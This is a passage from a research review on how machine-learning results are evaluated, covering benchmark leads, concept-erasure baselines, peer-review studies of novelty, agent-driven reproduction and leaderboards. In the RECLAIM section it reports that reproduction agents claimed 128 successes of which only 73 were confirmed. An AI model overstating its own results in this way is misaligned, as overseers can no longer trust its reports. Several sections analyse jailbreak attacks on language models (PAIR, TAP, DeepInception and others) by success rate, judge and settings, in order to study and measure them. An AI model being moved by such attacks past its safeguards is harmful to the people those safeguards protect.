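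| What readers may assume | Test | Share of pairs that fail, across the ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is large enough to matter | The average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks | 3–55% |
| The winner is usually better | It wins on more than 60% of tasks | 21–60% |
| The result doesn't depend on a few tasks | Reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of tasks | 32–75% |
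| All of these | All three tests | 39–75% |

Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on one task and loses by half a point on each of nine others. A's average is 0.55 points higher, but it fails all three tests. It wins on only 10 per cent of tasks, and removing that task would put B ahead. The claim that A has the best average is still true, and A might be the right choice for someone who cares about that one task, but failing a test means that the claim should be narrower.

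Oh answers the objection that the thresholds are arbitrary by arguing that they are lenient and that failure rates stay above 50 per cent when any of them is loosened. That can't be true of every benchmark, since four of the ten are already below 50 per cent at the standard thresholds. The failure rate on one language benchmark was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57, which is evidence against the objection that larger benchmarks would solve the problem.

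Oh recommends that authors write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and report how often and by how much their method wins. This would take almost no extra work, but it wouldn't reveal unequal tuning, because the tests take the reported scores as given. A badly tuned competing method makes a lead look large, consistent and stable, so an unfair comparison could easily pass all three tests.

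### Does this apply to safety research?

The arithmetic applies to any field where researchers choose their own settings and baselines, and concept erasure leaves plenty of room for both choices. In one set of tests, training ESD for longer made a bigger difference than many papers claim for a new method. CeFlune's six-image lead over STEREO is roughly one standard deviation of the chance variation in such a score. Picking the best of five equally good versions would produce a lead of about that size, though this doesn't show that CeFlune's lead arose that way.

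Concept erasure papers compare their methods with more rivals than pruning papers did. The six papers compared earlier used between six and nine in their main nudity tests. But there are so many methods to choose from that a paper can still omit better ones. If five of the 26 methods in Kim and Qi's 2025 survey were better than a new one, a random selection of seven from the survey would include none of those five about 18 per cent of the time. In language-model unlearning, OpenUnlearning avoided unequal tuning by giving every method the same number of trials.

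Safety researchers often lack an agreed measure of success. Someone comparing two differential equation solvers can measure the error of each and then compare their speed at equal accuracy. Concept erasure researchers could likewise compare how much of a concept each method removes when both preserve everything else equally well. But they don't agree on how to measure removal or preservation, so a stronger baseline alone can't settle which method is best.

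Research on safeguards also differs from research on pruning because an attacker can adapt to a safeguard, while a pruned network faces the same test images however it was made. Papers on safeguards can therefore have weak attacks as well as weak baselines. If a team tunes its defence carefully but runs each attack only once, at default settings, the defence will look stronger than it is.

The number of attempts matters too. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, it has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a chance of over 99 per cent in 100. Researchers bias their results when they take the best of many tries for their own method, but allowing an attacker many tries is a realistic test.

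Unpublished failures may also do more harm in safety research. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that relying on positive results can lead to ineffective policy, because policymakers don't see all the evidence. A regulator who reads only about successful erasure could overestimate what a company can remove from its model.

A weak baseline leaves the size of a method's gain unknown, but it doesn't prove that the method is worthless. A fair test can confirm part of the gain, as it did for three of the ten differential-equation results. A safeguard can also be useful without being the best. It may be quicker to apply, as RECE is with its three-second edit, or it may stop an attack that a higher-scoring method misses. Each of these claims needs its own comparison.

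## What do peer review records say about novelty and baselines?

Peer reviewers can challenge an inflated claim or ask for a missing baseline before a paper appears, but most conferences keep at least some of their reviews private. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the few that publish them all. It uses OpenReview, a website that shows each submission with its reviews, the authors' replies and the decision. Rejected papers stay on the site too, so readers can compare them with accepted papers to see which complaints go with rejection.

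In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) analysed 19,077 papers and 74,776 reviews from 2024 and 2025. Most papers had three to five reviewers, who described strengths and weaknesses and gave an overall rating of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. Authors could then reply in a rebuttal, and reviewers could change their ratings. OpenReview displays only the final ratings, so the team saved the earlier ones when the conference released them.

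### Which complaints go with low ratings

For a sample of 4,000 papers, Kargaran and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, sort the strengths and weaknesses in each review into categories. They then used multinomial logistic regression to predict the reviewer's rating before the rebuttal. The regression estimates the probability of each of four rating bands (1 or 3, 5, 6, and 8 or 10):

P(band *k*) = exp(*b*ₖ + Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ*x*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*b*ₘ + Σⱼ *w*ₘⱼ*x*ⱼ)

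Each *x*ⱼ is a feature of the review, such as whether it criticises novelty or how many words it spends on weaknesses. The weight *w*ₖⱼ measures how strongly that feature indicates band *k*, and *b*ₖ is the band's starting level. Kargaran and colleagues put all the features on a common scale to make the weights comparable. The table gives the average absolute value of each weight.

| Feature of the review | Average weight |
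|---|---|
| Criticism of novelty and contribution | 0.47 |
| Criticism of experiments | 0.32 |
| Length of the weaknesses section | 0.25 |
| Criticism of methodology | 0.23 |
| Praise of writing | 0.23 |
| Praise of experiments | 0.18 |
| Praise of novelty and contribution | 0.18 |

A weight of 0.47 means that one unit of the feature multiplies or divides a band's exponential term by about 1.6. For a weight of 0.32, the factor is about 1.4. Criticism of novelty also has a much larger weight than praise, so it is a stronger indicator of the rating.

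The most common complaints about novelty were overlap with prior work, lack of originality and lack of a clear contribution. The most common complaints about experiments included weak or missing baselines, too few datasets and missing ablations (tests that remove one part of a method to see what it adds). Reviewers evidently know about both problems that affect concept erasure papers.

None of this shows that a novelty complaint lowers a rating, and Kargaran and colleagues describe their results as correlational. Reviewers write their comments and choose their ratings together, so someone who has already decided to reject a paper may cite a lack of novelty as a reason. A paper's poor quality may also lead to both the complaint and the low rating. The regression doesn't predict ratings very well. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each band equal weight and has a maximum of 1, was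 0.49 with all the features and 0.43 with word counts alone.

### What reviewers mean by novelty

*ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) distinguishes, across all review comments, between claims that others can check and judgements of a contribution's value. Checkable claims include "X already proposed this" and comments that a baseline is missing, while "too incremental" and "the novelty is insufficient for this venue" are value judgements.

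Three language models labelled 17,654 comments on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. By majority vote, 80.5 per cent of the comments assessed claims or scholarly standards, and 17.4 per cent judged novelty, significance or fit with the conference. The 17.4 per cent may be too high. In a smaller set of 470 comments, the models found 75 judgements of novelty, significance or fit, while a majority of five human readers found 51. If the models overcounted by the same proportion in the main set, the true share would be about 12 per cent.

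Value judgements are a small part of what reviewers write, but criticism of novelty and contribution was the best predictor of ratings in the earlier years. The two studies' categories don't match exactly, because Kargaran and colleagues count overlap with earlier work under novelty, while Na and Kim would often count it as a checkable claim.

*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) examines how reviewers judge novelty. The lead author read the relevant review passages for 182 ICLR 2025 papers whose reviews discussed novelty at length, looking for recurring patterns. Reviewers often checked a paper's account of earlier work themselves. Some judged the paper as a whole, while others took each contribution separately. Some looked mainly at the method, and others at the complete system and how mature the field was. Reviewers also pointed out missing comparisons and asked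 whether an improvement came from a new idea or from implementation details.

Those are the right questions to ask about concept erasure, but reviewers often disagree on the answers. Afzal and colleagues found that pairs of human reviewers reached the same conclusion about novelty 62.8 per cent of the time. They used a language model to make the comparisons, based on summaries it had written from the reviewers' scattered remarks. The study also used papers with unusually extensive discussion of novelty, so agreement on an ordinary submission could be higher or lower.

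### Novelty scores and overall quality

In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers for separate scores for "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance". Schopf and Färber (2026) used these scores in *Is this Idea Novel?* to build a benchmark for automated judges. They dropped papers whose scores differed by more than one point between reviewers, because people's judgements of novelty vary so much.

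Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found that ICLR reviewers' novelty scores were hard to separate from overall quality. Among papers whose reviewers largely agreed, they compared the 100 with the highest technical novelty scores to the 100 with the lowest. ICLR had accepted 88 of the highest-scoring papers and rejected 99 of the lowest-scoring ones. When they repeated the comparison for empirical novelty, the figures were 95 and 99.

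RAG-Novelty, an automated judge that is given a paper's title and abstract along with related work, seemed to predict the technical novelty scores well, with a rank correlation of 0.69. But when Liu and Zhai replaced each paper's related work with that of a randomly chosen paper, the correlation was still 0.68, so the judge made little use of earlier research. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone.

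These results come from the extremes, where good papers are likely to be good in several ways at once, so they don't show that reviewers can't recognise novelty. But a high novelty score can't establish that a method differs much from its predecessors, because reviewers may have given it for clear writing, strong results or an important problem.

### Disputes that name an earlier paper

Liu and Zhai also searched for cases where a reviewer disputes a paper's novelty by naming earlier work. They started with the reviews of 8,294 ICLR papers from 2022 and 2023, which contained about 64,000 sentences that mention a citation. A search for phrases such as "not novel" and "very similar to" reduced these to 4,109 sentences. A language model then picked out the genuine disputes and identified the work that the reviewer had named. Liu and Zhai could match that work to a known paper in 563 cases.

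In 353 of the 563 cases (63 per cent), the submission had not cited the earlier paper, so reviewers were often adding a comparison that the authors had missed or left out. The 563 cases involve at most 7 per cent of the submissions, but the search would have missed disputes worded differently and references too vague to trace. Liu and Zhai kept 197 cases for their benchmark and used a language model to audit 50 of them. The model classified 86 per cent of those 50 as real disputes linked to the right earlier paper.

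Reviewers who dispute a paper's novelty can be wrong. *PRISM* (2026) tests whether reviewers' statements about novelty, favourable or not, are supported by papers published by the year of submission. It scores each statement from −2 to 2 and rescales the average to between 0 and 1. Human and automated reviewers mostly averaged between 0.73 and 0.87. A score of 0.75 corresponds to partial support, so the typical statement had some basis in the literature.

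ICLR often accepted papers even when a reviewer had attributed a contribution to a named earlier work. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 160 such papers from 2022 and 2023. ICLR accepted 62 and rejected 96, and the outcome of the other two is unknown. The acceptance rate was 39 per cent, compared with about 31 per cent for all submissions in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough because the years differ, the 160 papers are not a random sample and the overall rate counts withdrawn papers.

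Reviewers have a good reason to accept some of these papers. Most papers make several contributions, and one can be old while the rest are new. Receler, for example, uses ESD's loss unchanged but adds a loop that trains against adversarial prompts. A reviewer can correctly say that the loss is not new, but that doesn't make the whole method old.

### Can software judge novelty more consistently?

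Reviewers disagree so often that an automated judge might at least be more consistent, applying one standard to every paper. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues tested this with six language models in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026). They used reviewers' comments to select abstracts from two groups of ICLR 2026 papers. In the first group, most reviewers had praised the paper's originality and none had disputed it. In the second, most had disputed it and none had praised it. Each model either judged one abstract at a time or chose the more novel of two.

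Small changes to the instructions had large effects. In some cases, telling a model that reviewers had found only one idea in each pair novel, without saying which, changed its answer on more than half of the pairs and shifted its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. When the models judged single abstracts, removing a warning against trivial contributions raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 from 66.6 to 76.6 (out of 100) but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.5 to 73.9. Giving the models related papers or more time to reason did not reliably help.

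The accuracy figures have the same weakness as ICLR's novelty scores. To count as novel, a paper also had to be accepted and rank in the top tenth of its subject area, so a model that recognised only quality would still score well. The instability is more reliable evidence because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

Newer models also differ in their novelty judgements. In *rTaste* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each searched the literature and classified 415 proposed experiments as equivalent to existing work, a close variant of it or distinct from it. Opus classified 387 as distinct, and Sol classified 298 as distinct. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.27, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how often each model used each label, this implies that they agreed on about 77 per cent of the experiments,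 compared with 69 per cent expected by chance.

Judges can also look strict by rejecting almost everything. Liu and colleagues rewrote 95 recent papers as 380 proposals that looked new, then tested seven existing novelty checks on them, supplying a small library of earlier work for each proposal. One check rejected all 380 proposals when the library contained the original paper, but it still rejected 359 when the original was missing. Another check did much better, rejecting 368 with the original in the library and 31 without it. Liu and colleagues' own system, ClaimNov, rejected 367 with the original and 18 without it.

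But in a test on the 160 disputed ICLR papers, ClaimNov put the paper that the reviewer had named at the top of its ranking in only 21 per cent of cases, from a library of about 20 papers. A simple measure of text similarity did so in 37 per cent. So software can spot a disguised copy, but it is much worse at finding the particular overlap that an expert had in mind. Most overlap between concept erasure methods is of the second kind, where a new method keeps one term of an earlier equation and changes another.

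### How concept erasure papers present their novelty

The evidence on concept erasure is more limited. It consists of abstracts and successive versions of five papers, without their review threads, so it doesn't show which baselines reviewers asked for, what they thought of the novelty claims, or what authors added in response.

One of the five papers did gain comparisons over time. An early abstract on Pham and colleagues' project page describes tests of five erasure methods, while the version for a 2023 NeurIPS workshop covers seven. They probably added the two methods because the field was growing so quickly. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2024, but that conference's reviewers probably didn't prompt the change, because Pham and colleagues date their list of methods to 19 September 2023, before reviewing began.

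The other four papers each propose a method, and their abstracts claim novelty in different ways. *Concept Pinpoint Eraser* (2025) first argues that changing only the cross-attention layers amounts to adding linear modules, which may fail to preserve a wide range of other concepts. Readers can check this argument, even if they dislike the phrase "novel framework" that follows it.

Bui and colleagues distinguish AGE from earlier methods by saying that those methods commonly map a target to a fixed, generic anchor. This describes common practice fairly, although UCE already let users choose any anchor. A useful evaluation would therefore compare AGE's automatically chosen anchors with ones carefully chosen by hand, as well as with the empty prompt.

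*EraseAnything* (2025) claims to be the first method developed specifically for flow-based image generators such as Flux. That can be true even if much of the method, including its version of ESD's loss, comes from earlier work. A reviewer could still have asked for baselines adapted to Flux from 2023 methods, one of which later beat EraseAnything.

Miao and colleagues (2026) claim state-of-the-art erasure in *SDErasure* and a reduction in FID from 9.51 to 6.74. In the sentence with those numbers, they don't name the rival method that scored 9.51 or the reference images they used, and either detail could change how impressive the gain looks.

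ICLR accepted three of these methods, and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted EraseAnything. These acceptances don't show whether such claims helped, because they leave out rejected papers that made similar claims. ICLR also accepted Pham and colleagues' paper, whose main contribution was to show that existing methods fail, so reviewers do sometimes reward work that tests a field's claims without adding another erasure method.

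### Do demands for novelty improve papers or inflate them?

Team B, from the earlier example, changed only the anchor but presented the result as a new framework. If a reviewer wrote, "This is Team A's method with another anchor," Team B would have to admit the overlap or show that the new anchor matters. Team B could respond to a comment that said only "too incremental" by adding a second loss term and a grander name. That comment is also easier to write, because it doesn't require finding Team A's paper.

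Peer review gives researchers an incentive to make a small but useful improvement sound larger. Criticism of novelty was the best predictor of ratings, and authors can see that in the published reviews. Kargaran and colleagues also found that the overall rating correlates more strongly with the contribution score than with the soundness score. The case that reviewing encourages inflation rests mainly on this incentive, and no study here follows a paper through rejection and resubmission to see whether its authors renamed the method or made it more complicated.

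One of Liu and Zhai's checks suggests that new wording alone may do little to get a paper accepted. They asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to predict from the abstracts of 344 papers whether ICLR had accepted each one. The model's chance of ranking a random accepted paper above a random rejected one was 0.865 with the original abstracts and 0.846 after a thorough paraphrase. But the paraphrase kept every claim, including any exaggerated ones, and human reviewers may react to a striking name differently than the model does.

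The strongest evidence that reviewers improve papers comes from the 353 disputes that named work the authors had not cited. Rebuttals give weaker support. In 2025, the average rating rose for about half of all papers after the rebuttal, and clarifications backed by evidence, unlike vague defences, were associated with higher ratings. However, agreeing or disagreeing with the reviewer was almost as strongly associated with a rise as giving evidence, and the reviewer's initial rating mattered far more than either. The figures also don't show how many authors added a baseline.

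Peer review could improve individual papers without making the field's results easier to combine. One erasure paper's reviewers may ask for comparisons with MACE and RECE, and another's for comparisons with STEREO and AdvUnlearn. Both papers' tables would improve, but they might still have only ESD and UCE as common baselines. Reviewers judge one submission at a time, and nobody asks them to make its tests match those in other papers.

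OpenReview keeps the earlier PDFs of each submission, so researchers could measure some of these effects directly. For every concept erasure paper at ICLR, they could count the baselines before and after review and check which ones a reviewer had requested. They could also compare the name, equations and claims in rejected papers with those in later versions. If the name and claims became more ambitious while the equations stayed the same, that would be much better evidence of inflation than any correlation between complaints and ratings.

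## Do published safety results hold up when others run them?

Peer reviewers judge a paper mostly by what it reports, so someone has to run the method again to find out whether its results can be reproduced. In safety research, the most direct evidence concerns jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a language model do what its safeguards should prevent. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreak attacks, 22 of them with help from the original code. They matched each paper's target model, requests and settings as closely as they could, then compared the new attack success rate with the published one.

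### What an average difference of 0.26 points hides

The new rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This looks like almost perfect agreement, but reruns that come out too high cancel reruns that come out too low. Two reruns that missed by +20 and −20 points would average zero. Without the signs, the average difference was 5.7 points, and individual differences ranged from −16 to +20. (Three of the differences in the paper's table don't match the rates beside them. Recalculating all 30 gives an average of 5.9 instead of 5.7.)

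Eighteen of the 30 reruns were within five points of the published rate, six were off by five to ten points, and six were off by more than ten. Some of these differences are due to chance, because a common version of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains only 50 requests. If an attack works 85 per cent of the time and the requests are independent, two runs on a set of that size would differ by almost six points on average.

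Half of the attacks had published success rates above 90 per cent. In the reruns, these scored 3.2 points lower on average, while the other half scored 3.7 points higher. A rate close to 100 has little room to rise, and the highest published rates are the most likely to have been helped by luck or a favourable choice of settings. The reruns therefore narrowed the gaps between attacks and sometimes reversed them. Against the same target model, an attack called TAP had a published rate of 94 per cent and one called SATA-MLM had 68, but in the reruns TAP scored 86 and SATA-MLM scored 88.

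Fang and colleagues treated low results differently from high ones. When a rerun fell more than ten points short, another agent searched for mistakes and patched the code, and the team kept the patch unless it made the result worse. Six attacks went through this extra step, which cut their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without that gain, the overall mean would fall from +0.26 to about −1.5.

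Low results are worth checking for mistakes because an incomplete copy of an attack usually works less well than the original. But a faithful copy would also score low if the published rate was exaggerated, and the repair pass would then push its score towards the exaggerated rate. Results above the published rate got no such check. SATA-MLM's rerun scored 20 points above the published rate, partly because its retries were more reliable, so it may have been a better attack than the one in the paper.

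The choice of papers also limits the result. Fang and colleagues included only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, another standard set of requests, and tested one setting from each paper's main table. The 30 attacks come from 26 papers, because four papers contributed two versions each. The study did not cover attacks that need access to a model's internal workings. Within those limits, the reruns mostly matched the published rates to within a few points, closer than one might expect from the conflicting tables on concept erasure.

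Fang and colleagues found that having the original code made a large difference. Across five attacks, agents given only the paper had an average success rate of 66.5 per cent, and agents also given the code had 86.3 per cent. The average in the papers was 77.0 per cent. For one attack, having the code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points.

### Reproducible but not comparable

A result can be reproducible without being comparable to another paper's. The 30 published rates come from 14 combinations of request set, target model and judge (the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded). No combination covers more than seven attacks.

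An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the target model. TAP's rate of 86 per cent was against GPT-4o. Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using one set of requests and one judge, and TAP scored zero against GPT-5.1. Both results may be reproducible, since they are for different models. Another attack ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the ten models.

Attack settings also matter. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) ran two attacks under many settings, using 100 harmful requests and the same judge throughout.

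| Attack and target model | Settings tried | Best rate | Mean rate | Requests that succeeded under at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

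(For PAIR, the last column covers only the three settings that allowed the most rounds.)

A later paper that used PAIR as a baseline on Mistral-7B could report anything from 17 to 69 per cent, depending on which of the nine settings it ran. Maple and colleagues propose that papers publish a sensitivity measure alongside the best rate:

(best rate − mean rate) / best rate

This measure is 0 when every setting works equally well and approaches 1 when only one works. For PAIR on Mistral-7B it is (69 − 39.7)/69, or about 0.42, and for bijection learning on the same model it is 0.80.

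The measure depends on which settings researchers include. Six of PAIR's nine settings stop after one or two rounds, and the three longest average 59 per cent, only ten points below the best. Adding settings that nobody would use makes any attack look more sensitive. The last column of the table has a different weakness, because trying 36 settings also gives the attack 36 attempts. If a model's answers vary from run to run, repeating the best setting 36 times would also succeed on more requests than running it once, but the study doesn't test this.

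Maple and colleagues accept that the best rate is worth reporting, because a real attacker would look for the best setting, but they object to treating that rate as typical. A defender also needs to know how many requests succeed under at least one setting, which a list of separate rates doesn't show.

The choice of judge can change the result even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three small models with 50 requests and scored the answers with three judges. The first judge, keyword matching, counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which checks whether the answer refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is. The table gives average success rates across the three target models.

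| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

These four attacks rank in reverse order under keyword matching and Qwen3-30B. The attack in the top row ranks first of all eight under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of its final answers from one model and found that 31 only restated the request, without refusing or helping.

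No judge is consistently stricter than the others. The classifier gave DeepInception a success rate of zero, while Qwen3-30B gave it 37.3 per cent, but the classifier gave the higher rate for the attack in the top row. Nobody had validated the Qwen3 judge for this purpose, and the researchers ran the full experiment only once. The study therefore can't establish which rates are right, but it shows that rates from different judges shouldn't be ranked together.

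Changing the number and arrangement of attempts can also reverse a ranking. On one model, rewriting went from leading DeepInception by 32 points to trailing it by 50 when Nguyen and colleagues made such a change.

They also sent Llama 2 the 50 plain requests, with no attack, 100 times each. With a single attempt, the success rate was zero under all three judges. When they counted a request as a success if the judge accepted any of its 100 answers, the rate rose to 100 per cent with keyword matching, 80 with the classifier and 50 with Qwen3-30B. A rough manual check gave about 42 per cent. An attack that uses many attempts therefore needs a baseline that repeats the plain request just as often. Otherwise, researchers will credit the attack with some successes that came from repetition.

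The same distinction applies to the contradictory nudity scores in concept erasure. Even if each team reproduced its own scores, the scores would still conflict across papers. Reproducing them would rule out some mistakes and chance results, but it would not show which method is better.

### Why an agent's failure does not refute a paper

AI agents could rerun far more papers than people have time for, but so far they often fail. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, they set one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a computing budget. The agents succeeded in 73 of 400 runs, or 18 per cent.

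Success depended on what the original researchers had released. The best agent reproduced 41 per cent of the papers that came with code, data and a trained model. The best rate fell to 27 per cent when agents had to train the model themselves, and to 15 per cent when there was no code. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that needed a paid service or too much computing time, so the sample favoured papers that were easier to run. But they also did not test the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so stronger agents might do better.

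These rates reflect the agents' ability at least as much as the papers' reliability. Salunkhe and colleagues classified 299 failed runs, and in only 76 of them the agent ran the experiment faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. In the rest, the agent ran the wrong experiment, couldn't install the software, tested the wrong model or failed in some other way. Even the 76 don't necessarily show a problem with the papers, because random seeds and different hardware can also change a result, and no human repeated the experiments on the same machines.

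Human results suggest that reproduction rates depend heavily on who makes the attempt. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Edward Raff describes trying to reproduce 255 papers without the original code and succeeding with 162, or 64 per cent. The best agent reached 15 per cent without the original code, but the papers were different, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

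*Jailbreak Foundry* provides a more controlled example. Its agents exactly reproduced one attack's published success rate of 100 per cent. The rate fell to 46 per cent when Fang and colleagues replaced only the model that planned the work, and was 94 per cent when they used no planning model. Someone who saw only the 46 per cent result might have concluded that the original paper had exaggerated.

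An agent's own judgment of whether it succeeded is not reliable either. In RECLAIM, the agents claimed 128 successes, but a separate model that checked the logs and outputs confirmed only 73. It confirmed 10 for an agent that had claimed 43, and 27 for another that had claimed 19.

A larger effort in 2026 had similar trouble. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 conference papers. They fully reproduced 266, about 12 per cent. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some claims that a paper was wrong were themselves mistaken. The event also produced confirmed findings, including a flaw in a theorem about robustness, and some researchers began to correct their papers.

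A reproduction report can provide very little evidence about whether a result holds up. JIghomena's entry in the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* concerns a safety paper about detecting deception in models trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment consisted of five maths problems given to Claude Haiku 4.5. JIghomena classed the results as toy-scale and claimed no verified findings.

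Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday to replicate published research. They built 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent has to recreate one figure without seeing it. It has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor, so it often has to run a smaller version of the experiment. A judging model then scores the attempt on the figure's resemblance to the original, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of computing time and scientific integrity.

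Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 per cent of the machine-learning tasks and 60 per cent of the tasks from other sciences. This is evidence that the agent follows better research practice, but it doesn't measure how often published claims reproduce. The score averages five qualities, so an attempt can score well even if the paper's claim fails. A low score could reflect wasted computing time rather than a failed claim, and a claim that holds only at full scale might not show up in a 60-minute version.

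### Code, data and independent checks

Researchers now release much more of what others need to rerun their work. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check the documentation of 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. The improvement began before the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists.

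The same study estimates that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 per cent, but nobody reran the 56,800 papers. Coakley and colleagues assumed that 86 per cent of papers with code and data are reproducible, and 33 per cent of those with open data only. For 2024, this gives

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The remaining 9 per cent of papers used private data and add nothing to the total. The two assumed rates come from a small replication study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), which had six successes in seven attempts for papers with code and data, and five in 15 for the other group. With only seven attempts, the true rate for papers with code and data could be anywhere from about 49 to 97 per cent. The estimated level of reproducibility is therefore mostly a guess, although the rise in sharing is well established.

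A paper's code can be public without anyone having used it to check the paper. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for evidence of such checks in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent.

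This pilot study is weak evidence, as Navaie partly acknowledges. One person coded all ten papers and was also proposing research norms that include independent verification. A larger study with at least 30 papers and two coders is under way. The measure also misses replications carried out after a paper is published, so the result suggests that outside checks before publication are uncommon but doesn't show how many of the ten claims others tested later.

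### Direct reproductions of concept erasure

No published report seems to be devoted to reproducing the original results of a single concept erasure method. Pham and colleagues came closest in 2023. For all seven methods they examined, they used the developers' released models or unmodified public code. But their purpose was to recover erased concepts, not to check the original scores.

Two student projects re-examine whether the concepts erased in the ESD paper are really gone: Alyaqoub and Belfki's *Forgetting or Suppressing*, and *Stress-Testing Stable Diffusion Concept Erasure For DS 4440*. Neither is fully independent, because both appear on the website of David Bau's laboratory, and Bau co-wrote the ESD paper.

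Researchers routinely rerun erasure methods as baselines for new ones, and benchmarks have rerun many of them on common tests. These reruns seldom check the original result, because they usually change the prompts, the detector or the target. For example, *Concept Corrector* (2025) used RECE's official code, which came from experiments on nudity, to erase shocking images. A poor score on that task would be weak evidence against RECE's published nudity results.

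Neighbouring fields do have dedicated reproduction studies. *Reproducing DragDiffusion* (2026) supports the central claims of an image-editing method but finds that its performance is sensitive to a few settings. *Revisiting "Edit Away and My Face Will Not Stay"* (2026) examines a defence against malicious editing of people's photographs. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (K S and Hariharan, 2026) re-examines the language-model editing method from which SPEED took its strict constraint.

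The effort required is a poor explanation for the gap in concept erasure, since RECE's edit is quick and its nudity test needs only about an hour of image generation. Someone who knew which version of NudeNet the RECE paper used could try to reproduce its count of 66 exposed body parts in an afternoon.

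## Which changes to research practice would make progress measurable?

Rerunning RECE would take an afternoon but earn little credit, because conferences mostly reward new methods. Researchers have proposed several changes to what a paper must contain and what earns credit. Most make sense in principle but have little direct evidence behind them, and each would fix only some of the faults in the concept erasure literature.

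### A running record of published scores

A leaderboard collects the results for each test in one place, so anyone can look up a method's best score. Martin Ritzert describes one in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, a field where models make predictions about linked items, such as research papers that cite each other. A language model finds the results tables in each paper and copies the numbers. By 15 October 2026, it had extracted 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers.

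Two thirds of these papers contained outdated scores, which were often far too low. In 38.5 per cent of cases, a method's better published score would have closed at least half of its gap to the best method on the dataset.

Ritzert also found that a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network that processes each item separately and ignores the links between items, is hard to beat on some older datasets. On one of these, Cornell, the best published perceptron beat every other kind of method in 57.3 per cent of the papers that used the dataset. A test like that can't measure progress in learning from links. The comparison is somewhat harsh on early papers, because Ritzert used the best perceptron from any year, including later ones.

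Some evidence suggests that leaderboards improve comparisons. Outdated scores were less common on OGB, a collection of datasets with its own leaderboard. But they were also less common on LRGB, a fairly new collection, so the age of the datasets may be part of the explanation. Reprocessing all the papers takes only about three days on two graphics cards.

The main objection to relying on the best recorded score is that it may be lucky or come from a slightly different test. The second problem would be severe for concept erasure, where published nudity counts conflict even for the unmodified model. Leaderboard maintainers would therefore have to run the edited models themselves, much as ShrinkBench did for pruning and OpenUnlearning does for language models.

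### Simple baselines built by software

A leaderboard can't help if nobody has tried the simple method. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tested whether a language model could supply it. They took 36 prediction tasks from studies in leading scientific journals, each of which had introduced a deep learning method. Claude Opus 5 then wrote a script for each task, with 30 minutes of running time, no graphics card and no pretrained models. The team repeated this five times per task and measured

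strength = (baseline − trivial) / (deep model − trivial)

where each term is a score and "trivial" means a rule such as always guessing the commonest answer. The median strength was 95.5 per cent, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the typical baseline matched or beat the deep model.

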